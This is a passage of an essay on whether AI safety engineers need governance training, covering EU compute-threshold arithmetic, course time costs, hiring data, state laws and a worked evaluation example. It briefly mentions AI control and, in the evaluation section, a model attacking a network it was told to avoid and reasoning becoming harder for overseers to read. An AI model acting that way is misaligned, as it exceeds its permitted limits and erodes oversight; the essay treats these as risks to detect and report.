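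A compute rule is a good teaching example because any engineer who trains models can follow the arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

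In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues explain why a law might use training compute to decide which companies have duties. Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and the developer's budget, so the duties fall mostly on rich companies with advanced models. A company can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders may be able to check it. Erben and colleagues consider compute an imperfect measure but the best available before deployment.

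Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a dense transformer, which means it uses every parameter for every token. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. The total is therefore about six times the parameters times the tokens:

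$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}.$$

This is 10% below the threshold. If the company used 17 trillion tokens, the total would be $1.02 \times 10^{25}$ and the duties would apply. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to. The notice must include the estimate and the method behind it.

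PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines that fits the formula. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe a hardware-based method. An engineer estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. PPC Land gives another of the guidelines' examples, a model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and used $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip, roughly half the advertised top speed.

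Comparing the two methods can expose mistakes. The second model has one billion parameters, so the formula implies about 108 trillion tokens, an enormous amount for such a small model. An engineer checking these figures would ask what else the chips had been used for.

She also has to know what to count. If the company used another $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to generate artificial training text, including them would bring the planned model to $1.05 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. An engineer can measure each process and look up the official rules, but somebody first has to decide which processes belong in the total.

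#### Who could check the figure

The company's engineers know the model's size, the amount of data and the chip time. A cloud provider knows the chip time but may not know the other two. An outside expert could compare the company's two estimates, and a whistleblower could reveal a false one. If the company owns its data centres, there is no cloud provider to ask.

An undeclared training run is harder to catch because there is no reported figure to check. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large clusters to find such runs, and a reliable way to classify computing work would help with that. Proofs of what a developer ran are more useful for checking declared runs.

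#### How a risky model can stay below it

A company can keep a powerful model under the threshold without lying about anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four techniques that other researchers identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation when people use the model

The paper illustrates the last of these with a capability that normally takes $10^{26}$ training operations. A model trained with only $10^{24}$ might reach it by trying each problem many times or reasoning for longer. None of the threshold rules the paper compares imposes duties based on computation used after training.

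Better training methods have a similar effect over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats them as the most widely discussed threat to compute rules, since each improvement lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. It also mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The EU has partly addressed distillation. When the Commission decides whether a distilled model is general-purpose, it also counts the original model's training, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

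Other developers might exceed the threshold without anyone noticing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. A developer who spreads a training run over many small clusters could evade the monitoring. A government could monitor smaller clusters too, but it would then have to track many more people's computers.

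The EU rule provides ways to correct mistakes in both directions. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and a provider above the threshold can contest the presumption.

#### Which decisions belong to engineers

| Question | What an engineer can supply | What needs a policy judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How many operations did the run take? | An estimate from the model's size or the chips' use | Nothing, once the rule says what to count |
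| What counts as training? | A list of processes and the size of each | Which ones to include |
| Can an outsider check the figure? | Tools and their error rates | How much error and intrusion to accept |
| Where should the threshold be? | What models at each level can do | Which models should carry the duties |
| What if a model below it looks dangerous? | Test results | Whether to impose the duties anyway |

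Updating the threshold shows why engineers can't make all these decisions. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise as companies build bigger ones. If the purpose were to catch every model able to help someone build a weapon, the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. If improvements halved the computation needed each year, a capability that takes $10^{25}$ operations today would take $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ in two years. An engineer can estimate the rate of improvement, but that estimate doesn't determine which purpose the rule should serve.

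### What BlueDot taught as technical governance

One might expect a session on technical governance to spend most of its time on the engineering in that table. The session BlueDot ran in March 2024 did not. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) gives 45 of its 110 minutes to judging six policy proposals:

- minimum information security standards for US AI companies
- a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as GPT-4
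- immigration rules to attract machine learning engineers from Russia to the United States
- a ban on China's access to Nvidia's best AI chips
- a treaty under which countries track their AI chips and publish the details
- a ban on private US organisations training models 100 times larger than GPT-4

Participants voted on whether each proposal would reduce AI risk over the next 15 years, going with their gut if they lacked evidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and asked how a good proposal might backfire. Under the plan, they were to discuss implementation, and the technical work it would involve, only if they had time.

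Another 30 minutes went to peer teaching. Each participant had researched one intervention beforehand and explained it to a partner. The partner then had to tell the group from memory what the intervention was, how it reduced risk and what people had done about it. The two to three hours of preparation may have been more technical, but a participant could have done well in this discussion without knowing how to count the operations in a training run.

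For the next edition, BlueDot moved AI control into a new session, partly because of the poor fit and the amount of governance to cover. BlueDot Impact (2024) also had reasons unrelated to governance. Participants were interested in two subjects missing from the course: robustness against inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model. The new session covered these alongside control and brought the course up to eight sessions, the number most BlueDot courses had.

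Moving control fits the definition from Reuel and colleagues, because control makes a model safer to use even if no rule requires it. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an influential essay, drew the boundary differently, and a later update added AI control to its list of technical work in governance. The same hour on control could therefore count as governance in one course but not in another.

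The governance readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* became more technical. In 2023, the unit assigned 100 minutes of reading, including general pieces on policy levers and on how AI governance could matter. A later edition assigned 80 minutes, including *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* and readings on compute, the science of evaluations and the weaknesses of AI watermarks, which are signals meant to identify AI-generated content.

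### Why governance might need more engineers

In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger wants researchers to do much more technical work that supports governance. He agrees that alignment alone isn't enough, because if AI made everyone far more intelligent, many people would exploit flaws in laws and norms that they can't exploit today.

Krueger also dislikes the term "alignment tax", meaning the extra resources needed to make a system aligned, because it suggests that a company can pay once and have an aligned system. Some of those resources go into establishing that the system is safe. For example, an organisation that keeps people in charge of decisions may take weeks to discuss a result, while a rival that leaves decisions to AI could act within milliseconds. If Krueger is right about how large this gap in speed will become, few companies will accept the delay unless they can check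 that their rivals accept it too, and engineers would have to build the means of checking.

He goes further, saying that people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time and should start preparing now. He also thinks the AI safety community has neglected the relevant expertise of AI ethics researchers, which suggests that a course designer could look for teachers among them.

*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* describes the engineering jobs in more detail. Governments need ways to catch violators, and they are more likely to accept checks that are cheap and don't expose military or commercial secrets. Engineers could develop devices on chips that count operations, network equipment that recognises large training runs, or software that searches satellite images for hidden data centres. The essay compares these tools with the equipment the International Atomic Energy Agency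 uses to check compliance with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In 2022 it put the number of people doing such work on large-scale AI risks at 8 to 15 full-time equivalents, based on one expert's estimate.

Engineers can also make rules easier to follow. *Building technology to drive AI governance* argues that technically skilled people should build ways to measure AI systems and make good practice easier, because a lack of such technology holds governance back. The engineer who cut her safety method's delay from two months to three weeks would be doing this kind of work, because a regulator could more easily require the faster version.

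People who want to specialise can find some research training. MATS's *Mauricio Baker* describes a mentor from the research organisation RAND who has worked on governing AI hardware, especially export controls and ways to verify international agreements. A fellow with such a mentor could spend months on a problem that an alignment course covers in an hour.

### Building a rule without judging it

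An engineer could learn to count operations and verify training runs without asking whether a compute threshold is a good idea. Critics could fairly say that this teaches her to build whatever a government or employer requests. In a comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work*, a software engineer who had moved into AI policy asked who would use the proposed tools and how they could do so responsibly. The essay's author replied that they had assumed technical readers would have limited interest in governance and would already be thinking about the effects of their work, but conceded that the second assumption might be too optimistic.

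Reuel and colleagues don't claim to fill this gap. They take no position on whether the governance proposals behind the technical problems they list are desirable, and they warn against relying on technical fixes for political problems. Including affected countries in international negotiations, for instance, may need mostly non-technical solutions.

A technical syllabus would omit much of what people learn about those negotiations. In the 2023 governance course that Reynolds recorded, the week on international agreements included a paper on verifying rules about large training runs. An engineer would still read that paper, but she would probably skip the historical case studies of agreements and the introduction to how governments cooperate.

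Another comment on *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* relays an account of engineers who helped design monitoring for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions. They reportedly tried to make the system more technically perfect than the governments politically required, which delayed negotiations and let the treaty's opponents claim that its guarantees were inadequate. The story is second-hand, but it describes a mistake that more technical training would not have prevented.

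Supporters of technical governance can reply that nobody can judge a rule properly without knowing whether it would work. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarking, which policymakers promoted even though it was uncertain whether the technology could do what they wanted. An engineer who understood its limits could have explained them to policymakers without having studied law. Bucknall wants policymakers to set goals and technical experts to work out what is feasible, with each side talking to the other.

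A technical syllabus would also cover some international coordination. The same comment about the test ban mentions the sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union placed at missile factories under their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The sensors let each side monitor the other without intrusive inspections. Engineers who work on verifying training runs could make a similar agreement on AI possible.

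The reply is convincing about whether a rule is feasible, but not about what the rule is for. An engineer can know how to measure $10^{25}$ operations and still not know whether the threshold should go up or down. A teacher could partly fix this by asking, after the calculation, what should happen to the threshold over the next two years and how much error two rival governments would accept in each other's figures. The engineer wouldn't need a survey of AI law to answer, but she would need to think about the people who will use her measurement. The test-ban engineers would have benefited from discussing the second question before they designed their system.

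## What governance teaching costs in time

A teacher could put those two questions about the compute threshold to a class in perhaps twenty minutes. A full governance unit takes several hours, and supporters of separate tracks object that a technical course has no hours to spare. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the unit, the length of the course, and whether the designer removes other material to make room.

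### How long a governance unit takes

In the 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the governance week had 125 minutes of core reading and a 90-minute discussion, a total of just over three and a half hours before any exercises. The previous week, on interpretability and mathematical frameworks, had 115 minutes of reading, so governance took about as long as a technical topic.

BlueDot Impact's technical governance session of March 2024 took between 3 hours 50 minutes and 4 hours 50 minutes, including preparation. A governance unit the same size as those in its current technical course would take about five hours.

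A whole governance course takes far more time. BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance has six units, each with four to five hours of preparation and a two-hour discussion. That comes to 36 to 42 hours, which BlueDot rounds to 40. As recently as July 2026, BlueDot listed the course at 25 hours. An engineer taking both the technical and governance courses would now need 70 hours, up from 55.

Some courses are shorter. *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]* has eight sections of about two hours each, or 16 hours in total. Its sections on standards and regulations, non-proliferation and international agreements take about six hours together, slightly more than one BlueDot unit. Requiring engineers to "study governance" could therefore mean anything from four hours to 40.

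### Replacing, lengthening and adding a prerequisite

A course designer can make time for governance by removing technical material, making the course longer, or requiring another course first. The table compares these options for a five-hour governance unit and two possible prerequisites. It assumes a full-time bootcamp lasts four weeks at 40 hours a week, and a university course lasts 13 weeks at 10 hours a week, including homework.

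| Change | 30-hour course | Bootcamp, 160 hours | Semester, 130 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace five technical hours | 17% of the course | 3% | 4% |
| Add five hours | 35 hours | 165 hours | 135 hours |
| Require AGI Strategy first | 55 hours, 83% more | 185 hours, 16% more | 155 hours, 19% more |
| Require Frontier AI Governance first | 70 hours, 133% more | 200 hours, 25% more | 170 hours, 31% more |

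#### Replacing technical material

To make room for governance in the 30-hour course, the designer could drop a subject or trim 50 minutes from each of the six units. Trimming keeps every subject, but some are already short of time. BlueDot Impact reported that several participants in its June 2024 alignment course found the interpretability readings very tricky, and that more than one suggested spreading them over two sessions.

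The loss might be smaller than five hours, because the technical course already covers some related material. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* includes an hour on company safety testing, and *Unit 3* lists responsible scaling policies among the resources for it. The outline also includes an hour called "Building defences", for which *Unit 5* lists 50 minutes of reading on AI-enabled coups, people's gradual loss of power, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. These readings are about dangers rather than rules, but they would fit easily into a governance unit. If the new unit absorbed both hours, it would displace only three hours of other material, a tenth of the course.

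Course designers can't easily tell in advance which three hours matter least. In 2024 BlueDot Impact considered dropping AI control because later sessions didn't build on it, good resources were scarce, and people could learn it later fairly easily. BlueDot now lists control among the key techniques in its technical course. A designer who had cut it to make room for governance would probably have had to put it back.

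Five hours is a much smaller part of a bootcamp, but the organiser has to take them from another topic. Taking them all from a 40-hour week on evaluations would shorten that week by an eighth. In a university course, five hours is half a week's work. Giving governance one of 13 lectures would leave about 8% less class time for other topics.

#### Lengthening the course

Adding a governance unit to the 30-hour course would extend it to a seventh week for part-time participants. BlueDot also teaches the course in six days at five hours a day, so someone who takes a week off work to attend already gives up one day of a weekend. With a seventh day, they would give up the whole weekend.

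A bootcamp could fit in five more hours by adding an hour and a quarter to each week. University teachers usually can't add a week to the semester, but they could spread the reading over the existing 13 weeks, at about 23 minutes a week. In both cases the extra work is small enough that tired participants might do it badly.

#### Requiring another course first

Making the AGI Strategy course compulsory would add 25 hours, most of them not about governance. In early 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* listed only two core resources for its lesson on preventing dangerous AI training: an open letter calling for an international treaty and a chapter about a government AI project. An introduction to compute governance was optional. Even in the present version, an engineer would spend much of the time on other subjects, such as what drives AI progress.

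Admission is another obstacle. BlueDot Impact wrote in April 2026 that it rejects more than half of the applications to AGI Strategy. If the course became compulsory and BlueDot kept rejecting people at that rate, many engineers would never reach the technical course. They could read the free online material alone, which would take 15 hours instead of 25, at three hours of reading and writing for each of five units, but they would miss the discussions with people from other fields.

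Only engineers who would not otherwise have taken AGI Strategy would spend the extra time. BlueDot Impact says most people start with it before they specialise, though this may be less true of engineers.

In April 2026, BlueDot's governance course required learners to take the AGI Strategy course. It has since dropped that requirement and become longer. If AGI Strategy took 25 hours in April, as it did in July, a newcomer then needed 50 hours for the two courses, compared with 40 for the governance course now. Course designers can sometimes save learners time by including the necessary background in the course.

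A governance prerequisite probably suits bootcamps best. People can do the reading in the evenings before the bootcamp starts and keep the full-time weeks for work that needs a teacher, as ML4Good's participants do with their 10 to 20 hours of preparation. At a university, a prerequisite may mean another full course and a semester's wait, which would shut out students who discover AI safety late in their degree.

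The objection about time is therefore strong against adding governance to a short course, where it would take up a large share of the hours, and fairly weak against adding a few hours to a bootcamp or a semester. But people often take short courses to decide what to work on, when knowing about governance is most likely to affect their choice, whereas people who arrive at a bootcamp have usually gone further towards deciding.

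### What happened when a course got longer

The best data on lengthening a course come from BlueDot's 2024 alignment courses, which had seven taught sessions in March and eight in June. In June, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, which Jones compares with 71% in March.

The March figure is uncertain. Jones later gave it as 71%, but his earlier review of that course reported 74% attendance at the seventh session, the last taught one, and 54% at the eighth, the first project session. He may have corrected the records or counted participants differently. Attendance at the last taught session fell by either four or seven percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

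Even seven points could be chance. The reviews don't say how many people took each course, but suppose it was 200. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200} + \frac{0.67 \times 0.33}{200}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points. A fall of four points would be smaller than one standard error, and a fall of seven would be about one and a half.

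BlueDot Impact didn't assign people at random to the longer or shorter course, and it changed other things between March and June, including its advertising and exercises. It wrote in one place that the extra week "might" explain the lower attendance, and in another that it "probably" did. It also thought the June course might have done better than the March one, since so many people stayed for an additional week.

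Jones's March figures suggest that one more week usually lowers attendance only slightly. Attendance was 75% at the sixth session and 74% at the seventh. He used this to argue that having one fewer session than earlier courses had made only a minor difference to the final attendance figure. The sixth session covered governance, so there is no sign that it drove people away, although some who disliked it may have come back anyway.

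Other changes seem to have mattered more. By Jones's best estimate, 44% of participants attended the final taught session in March 2023, and attendance rose by about 30 points over the next year. The share who submitted a project rose from 36% in March 2024 to 50% in June, even though the June course was longer. BlueDot thought this might be partly because it kept people in the same group for the project phase and gave them templates. A course designer worried about dropouts may gain more from changes like these than from cutting a week of governance.

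#### What participants said they wanted

After the March course, Jones surveyed everyone BlueDot had accepted, including people who dropped out. He doesn't report how many replied. Requests for more technical content appeared in 6% of responses, and complaints about the intensity of the material or inaccurate reading times appeared in 3%. Jones also listed complaints that appeared in only 1% or 2% of responses, and none of them was about too much governance.

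Many participants said they most enjoyed the sessions on scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability because of their technical depth. This is the survey's best support for the time objection, since replacing either session would remove something participants especially valued. But people can enjoy a session without learning much from it, and some participants in less technical groups found the interpretability readings difficult.

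The ratings don't show that participants disliked governance. Core resources in the March course averaged 4.35 out of 5, from 6,118 ratings. Two of the four lowest-rated resources were about chips and computing power, but a third was an introduction to interpretability. In June, BlueDot Impact found that the readings averaged above 4 in every session, including governance, except "What is AI alignment?" The main complaints about the governance session were that discussions were too centred on the United States or led people to assume that Russia was a bad actor.

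All of this data comes from courses that included governance. BlueDot didn't compare them with a version without it, and the week it added in June was technical, so the data can't show how much time a governance requirement takes or what it achieves.

Newer figures are scarce. BlueDot Impact's pages for its current courses give no attendance or completion rates. BlueDot does report that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but that figure covers all its courses together, so it can't show whether engineers who also studied governance did better.

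### Whether a few hours can save months

Supporters of a requirement can reply that five hours is very little compared with the time an engineer could waste on a badly chosen project. Suppose the teaching takes $h$ hours, a bad project wastes $H$ hours, and the teaching leads a share $p$ of engineers to choose a useful project instead. It saves time overall if

$$p \times H > h.$$

A three-month project at 40 hours a week takes about 480 hours. A five-hour unit therefore saves as much time as it takes if it keeps one engineer in 96 from doing such a project. For AGI Strategy, which takes 25 hours, the figure is about one in 19, and for the 40-hour governance course it is one in 12.

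These thresholds are low, but the calculation assumes that the designer adds the five hours to the course. If the governance unit replaces a technical unit, it also has to do more good than that unit did. Technical units can change people's plans too. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a participant with a software engineering background writes that the unit on mechanistic interpretability "changed what I'm working on". This is only one person's account, but it supports the idea that a few hours can redirect months of work. A designer who cut interpretability to make room for governance might lose that effect.

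The evidence that people make poor choices about what to work on is stronger than the evidence that governance teaching helps. In its review of the June 2024 course, BlueDot Impact reported that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. Those participants had a governance session, which evidently didn't solve the problem. BlueDot tried to correct the misunderstanding by shaping their projects, found this insufficient, and decided to revise the session on what alignment is.

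A course designer may be able to get some of the same benefit, with almost no teaching time, by adding a question to a project proposal template about who would use the result and what might stop them. BlueDot thought its template had helped participants quite a lot in telling good research ideas from bad ones, though most went from "poor" to "okay".

BlueDot Impact has since tried spending much longer on the problem. Its *Context Week* describes a four-day residential experiment in Berkeley that ended on 3 September 2026. The 24 participants compared strategies for responding to advanced AI, debated positions the organisers assigned them, and wrote memos about their career options. The published account has no results. To test the reply, BlueDot could record what participants planned to work on before and after the week, then check what they were doing six months later. It would also need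 a comparison group, because people who apply for a week of career advice may be about to change their plans anyway.

### Governance inside technical exercises

Another reply is that engineers can learn governance while doing technical work, without a separate unit. A ten-minute governance question in each of the first five units of BlueDot's technical course would take 50 minutes in total, less than 3% of the course. After an exercise on evaluations, for example, engineers could write down who would act on the result and what score would change that person's decision.

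BlueDot Impact did something similar in March 2024. The first taught session included a 45-minute role-play in which participants learned that a secretive company would release a powerful AI system in 24 hours. BlueDot asked them who could stop the release and how. Participants then had to advise world leaders after hearing that North Korea had stolen the model's weights. In the discussion prompts for a later session, BlueDot pointed out that some methods of AI control make a system safer but less useful, and asked what might push a company towards safety or usefulness. An engineer who answered that question well would have worked out much of the adoption argument.

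Jones reports that most participants found the role-play and two other new activities engaging, and often said they had learned something, though some doubted that the scenario was realistic. This suggests that governance questions can fit into a technical course without annoying people, but BlueDot didn't test whether participants could answer such questions afterwards. Evidence on that has to come from engineering and computing degrees.

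Short questions also have practical weaknesses. A facilitator who is running late will drop them first, as BlueDot's plan for the technical governance session allowed. A question about who uses a test result fits naturally into an evaluation exercise, but a discussion of export controls would be out of place in a lesson on model internals. A designer who wants every engineer to understand export controls will still have to find extra hours.

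## Whether technical safety jobs call for policy knowledge

Extra hours of policy study are easier to justify if engineers will use the knowledge in their jobs. Employers rarely list policy knowledge as something they want from technical safety staff. But some of those staff now produce evidence that regulators can demand to see, and an engineer can break the rules about that evidence without realising it.

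### What employers look for

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety about hiring. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, reports that safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted people who could run and adapt experiments quickly. Nearly every role at those companies also required very strong software skills.

John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. For technical roles, they wanted people who could navigate large codebases, coordinate with other teams and pick promising research directions. They described a lack of policy knowledge as a problem only for governance roles, where many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

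Teichman does suggest that researchers would benefit from broad exposure to topics beyond machine learning, namely forecasting, the economics of computing power, and which dangers are plausible. Such training would be closer to BlueDot's AGI Strategy course than to a session on the EU's AI Act.

Leaders of AI safety organisations say policy experience is among the hardest qualities to find in applicants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which covers 38 of them. This probably reflects vacancies in policy teams rather than a weakness in engineers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, cites unpublished data that suggest a high need for people with both technical understanding and policy knowledge, but its author is less certain about governance hiring than about any other part of the field.

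Job postings give a larger sample. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* uses the skill tags on AI safety jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. The last column of the table shows how often a job tagged "research" was also tagged "policy".

| Employer | Postings | Tagged policy | Research postings also tagged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 90 (14%) | Not stated |
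| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 84 (39%) | 27 of 117 (23%) |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 128 (75%) | 39 of 69 (57%) |
| Nongovernmental organisations | 440 | 131 (30%) | 76 of 205 (37%) |
| Universities | 229 | 51 (22%) | 46 of 196 (23%) |

Information security was the most common tag at the companies, appearing on nearly half of their postings. Even the UK institute, which tests models for a government, paired research with software engineering more often than with policy.

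These figures probably count some legal or policy research jobs as "research", and many of the companies' 90 policy tags may belong to vacancies in their policy teams. The tags also cover only the most important skills for each job, so a job that requires an engineer to know three rules about testing would not get a policy tag. An employer is also unlikely to advertise for something it can explain in an engineer's first week. The postings are good evidence that most technical jobs don't require policy expertise, but they can't show whether those jobs require a little governance knowledge.

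### Rules that reach technical staff

#### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act puts its duties on companies rather than individual engineers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and fine providers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

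The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations. A provider can be fined for an incorrect or incomplete answer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but in December Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described them as less simple than that title suggests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Engineers have to explain what happened, even though lawyers may write the replies.

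The Code of Practice, which is voluntary to sign, describes in more detail how a provider can comply. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance in another way. At a company that has signed, evaluators and security engineers do most of the technical work, and they need to know what the company must report about their tests and safeguards.

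#### Article 4 on AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring staff to learn something. It originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, including awareness of AI's risks. In July 2026 the EU weakened this duty through a package of amendments called the Omnibus. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

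Recital 8 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of company, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, especially for smaller firms.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that companies need no standard course, certificate or AI officer, and can take into account what their staff already know. It recommends that training cover technical, legal and ethical aspects, and that companies keep records of it. An engineer who already understands models well might therefore need mainly the legal part.

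Article 4 weakly supports requiring a governance unit. It puts the duty on employers, not course designers, and a company could probably meet it with a short internal course about its own systems.

#### Three American states

Illinois's law for frontier developers closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

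In Illinois, developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, and register with the state. Engineers supply the risk assessments and will often be the first to see an incident, so they need to know what their company has promised in its framework and whom to tell if something goes wrong.

California's law also lets covered employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An engineer who doesn't know this may be less willing to report a danger.

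Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The threshold for large developers is more than \$500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer.

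The audits change what records engineers have to keep. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. A company can write a good framework without much help from its evaluators, but it needs their records to show an auditor that it followed the framework.

### One evaluation, followed to its report

In this example, a frontier developer has signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) and is about to release a model in Europe. One of its engineers has to find out whether the model could help criminals break into company networks. The figures are invented, but most of the rules come from the Code.

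She first has to choose what to measure. The company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Suppose its framework's top tier covers any model that can break into at least 30% of a set of realistic test networks. If she hasn't read the framework and gives the model a multiple-choice exam on network security, the score may be accurate, but nobody can use it to place the model in a tier.

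Then she decides how hard to push the model. With one attempt at each network and no outside tools, it succeeds 5% of the time. A criminal could try ten times. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

or 40%, well above the 30% limit. Under the Code, evaluators have to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and match the capabilities of likely misusers, as Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it. If she reports only the 5%, the company will put the model in the wrong tier.

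She has to keep records during the test because the company's report to the AI Office, called a Model Report, must describe the tasks, the scoring, how she drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare across versions and settings. If she saves only the final score, a colleague on the legal team can't reconstruct the rest.

The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose the model behaves alarmingly in four of 100 runs, for example by attacking a network it had been told to leave alone. The chance that five random samples miss all four is

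$$\binom{96}{5} \bigg/ \binom{100}{5} \approx 0.81.$$

So the random samples alone would probably leave out the most important finding. The Code covers this case by requiring the company to add any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. An engineer who knew only the rule about five random samples could follow it exactly and still give the AI Office a misleading picture. If she picked five reassuring examples by hand, she would also break that rule.

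The company will usually need outside evaluators too. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the engineer gives them only the ordinary product, its refusals may hide what the model can do. The company has to describe the access the evaluators had, so the AI Office could spot the problem.

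The AI Office must receive the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days, but only if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already explain why the risks are acceptable, so the engineer can't postpone the test until after the release.

Her work can also go out of date after the release. Another team might give the model a new tool that makes break-ins easier. If the tool materially undermines the company's case that the risk is acceptable, the company must redo the full risk assessment and update the report before releasing it. But the other team may see the tool as an ordinary product feature and never tell her.

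In Illinois, the company would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators were involved, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. From 2028, an auditor would also check whether the company followed its framework. If the framework promised ten attempts at each network and the engineer made one, the auditor could find a breach even if the model proved harmless.

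Much of what this engineer needs to know is ordinary good practice. A careful evaluator would allow repeated attempts and save her settings even if she had never read the Code. But she couldn't guess the company's own tiers, the rules about samples, or which changes require a new assessment. A colleague could probably put these on one page.

### Five jobs compared

How much an engineer needs to know beyond that page depends on her job. The last column is a judgement about where she could best learn it.

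| Job | Governance knowledge the work calls for | Where to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researcher | When a finding affects a safety report | A short briefing |
| Evaluator at a company | The company's framework and the rules on tests and records | Mostly at work |
| Evaluator at a government institute | Which decision a test informs, and what makes results comparable | At work, with policy colleagues |
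| External auditor | The law, the developer's framework and the limits on her own conduct | Before the first audit |
| Technical adviser to policymakers | How officials make and enforce rules | Experience in or near government |

An interpretability researcher at a university may need almost none of this policy knowledge. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a model goes on the market.

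At a frontier developer, the researcher's results can still matter to a regulator. The Code's examples of information that belongs in a Model Report include that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, and that training on examples of bad behaviour has made future bad behaviour harder to detect. The interpretability researcher may be the only person who has noticed such a change, so she should know to tell whoever writes the report.

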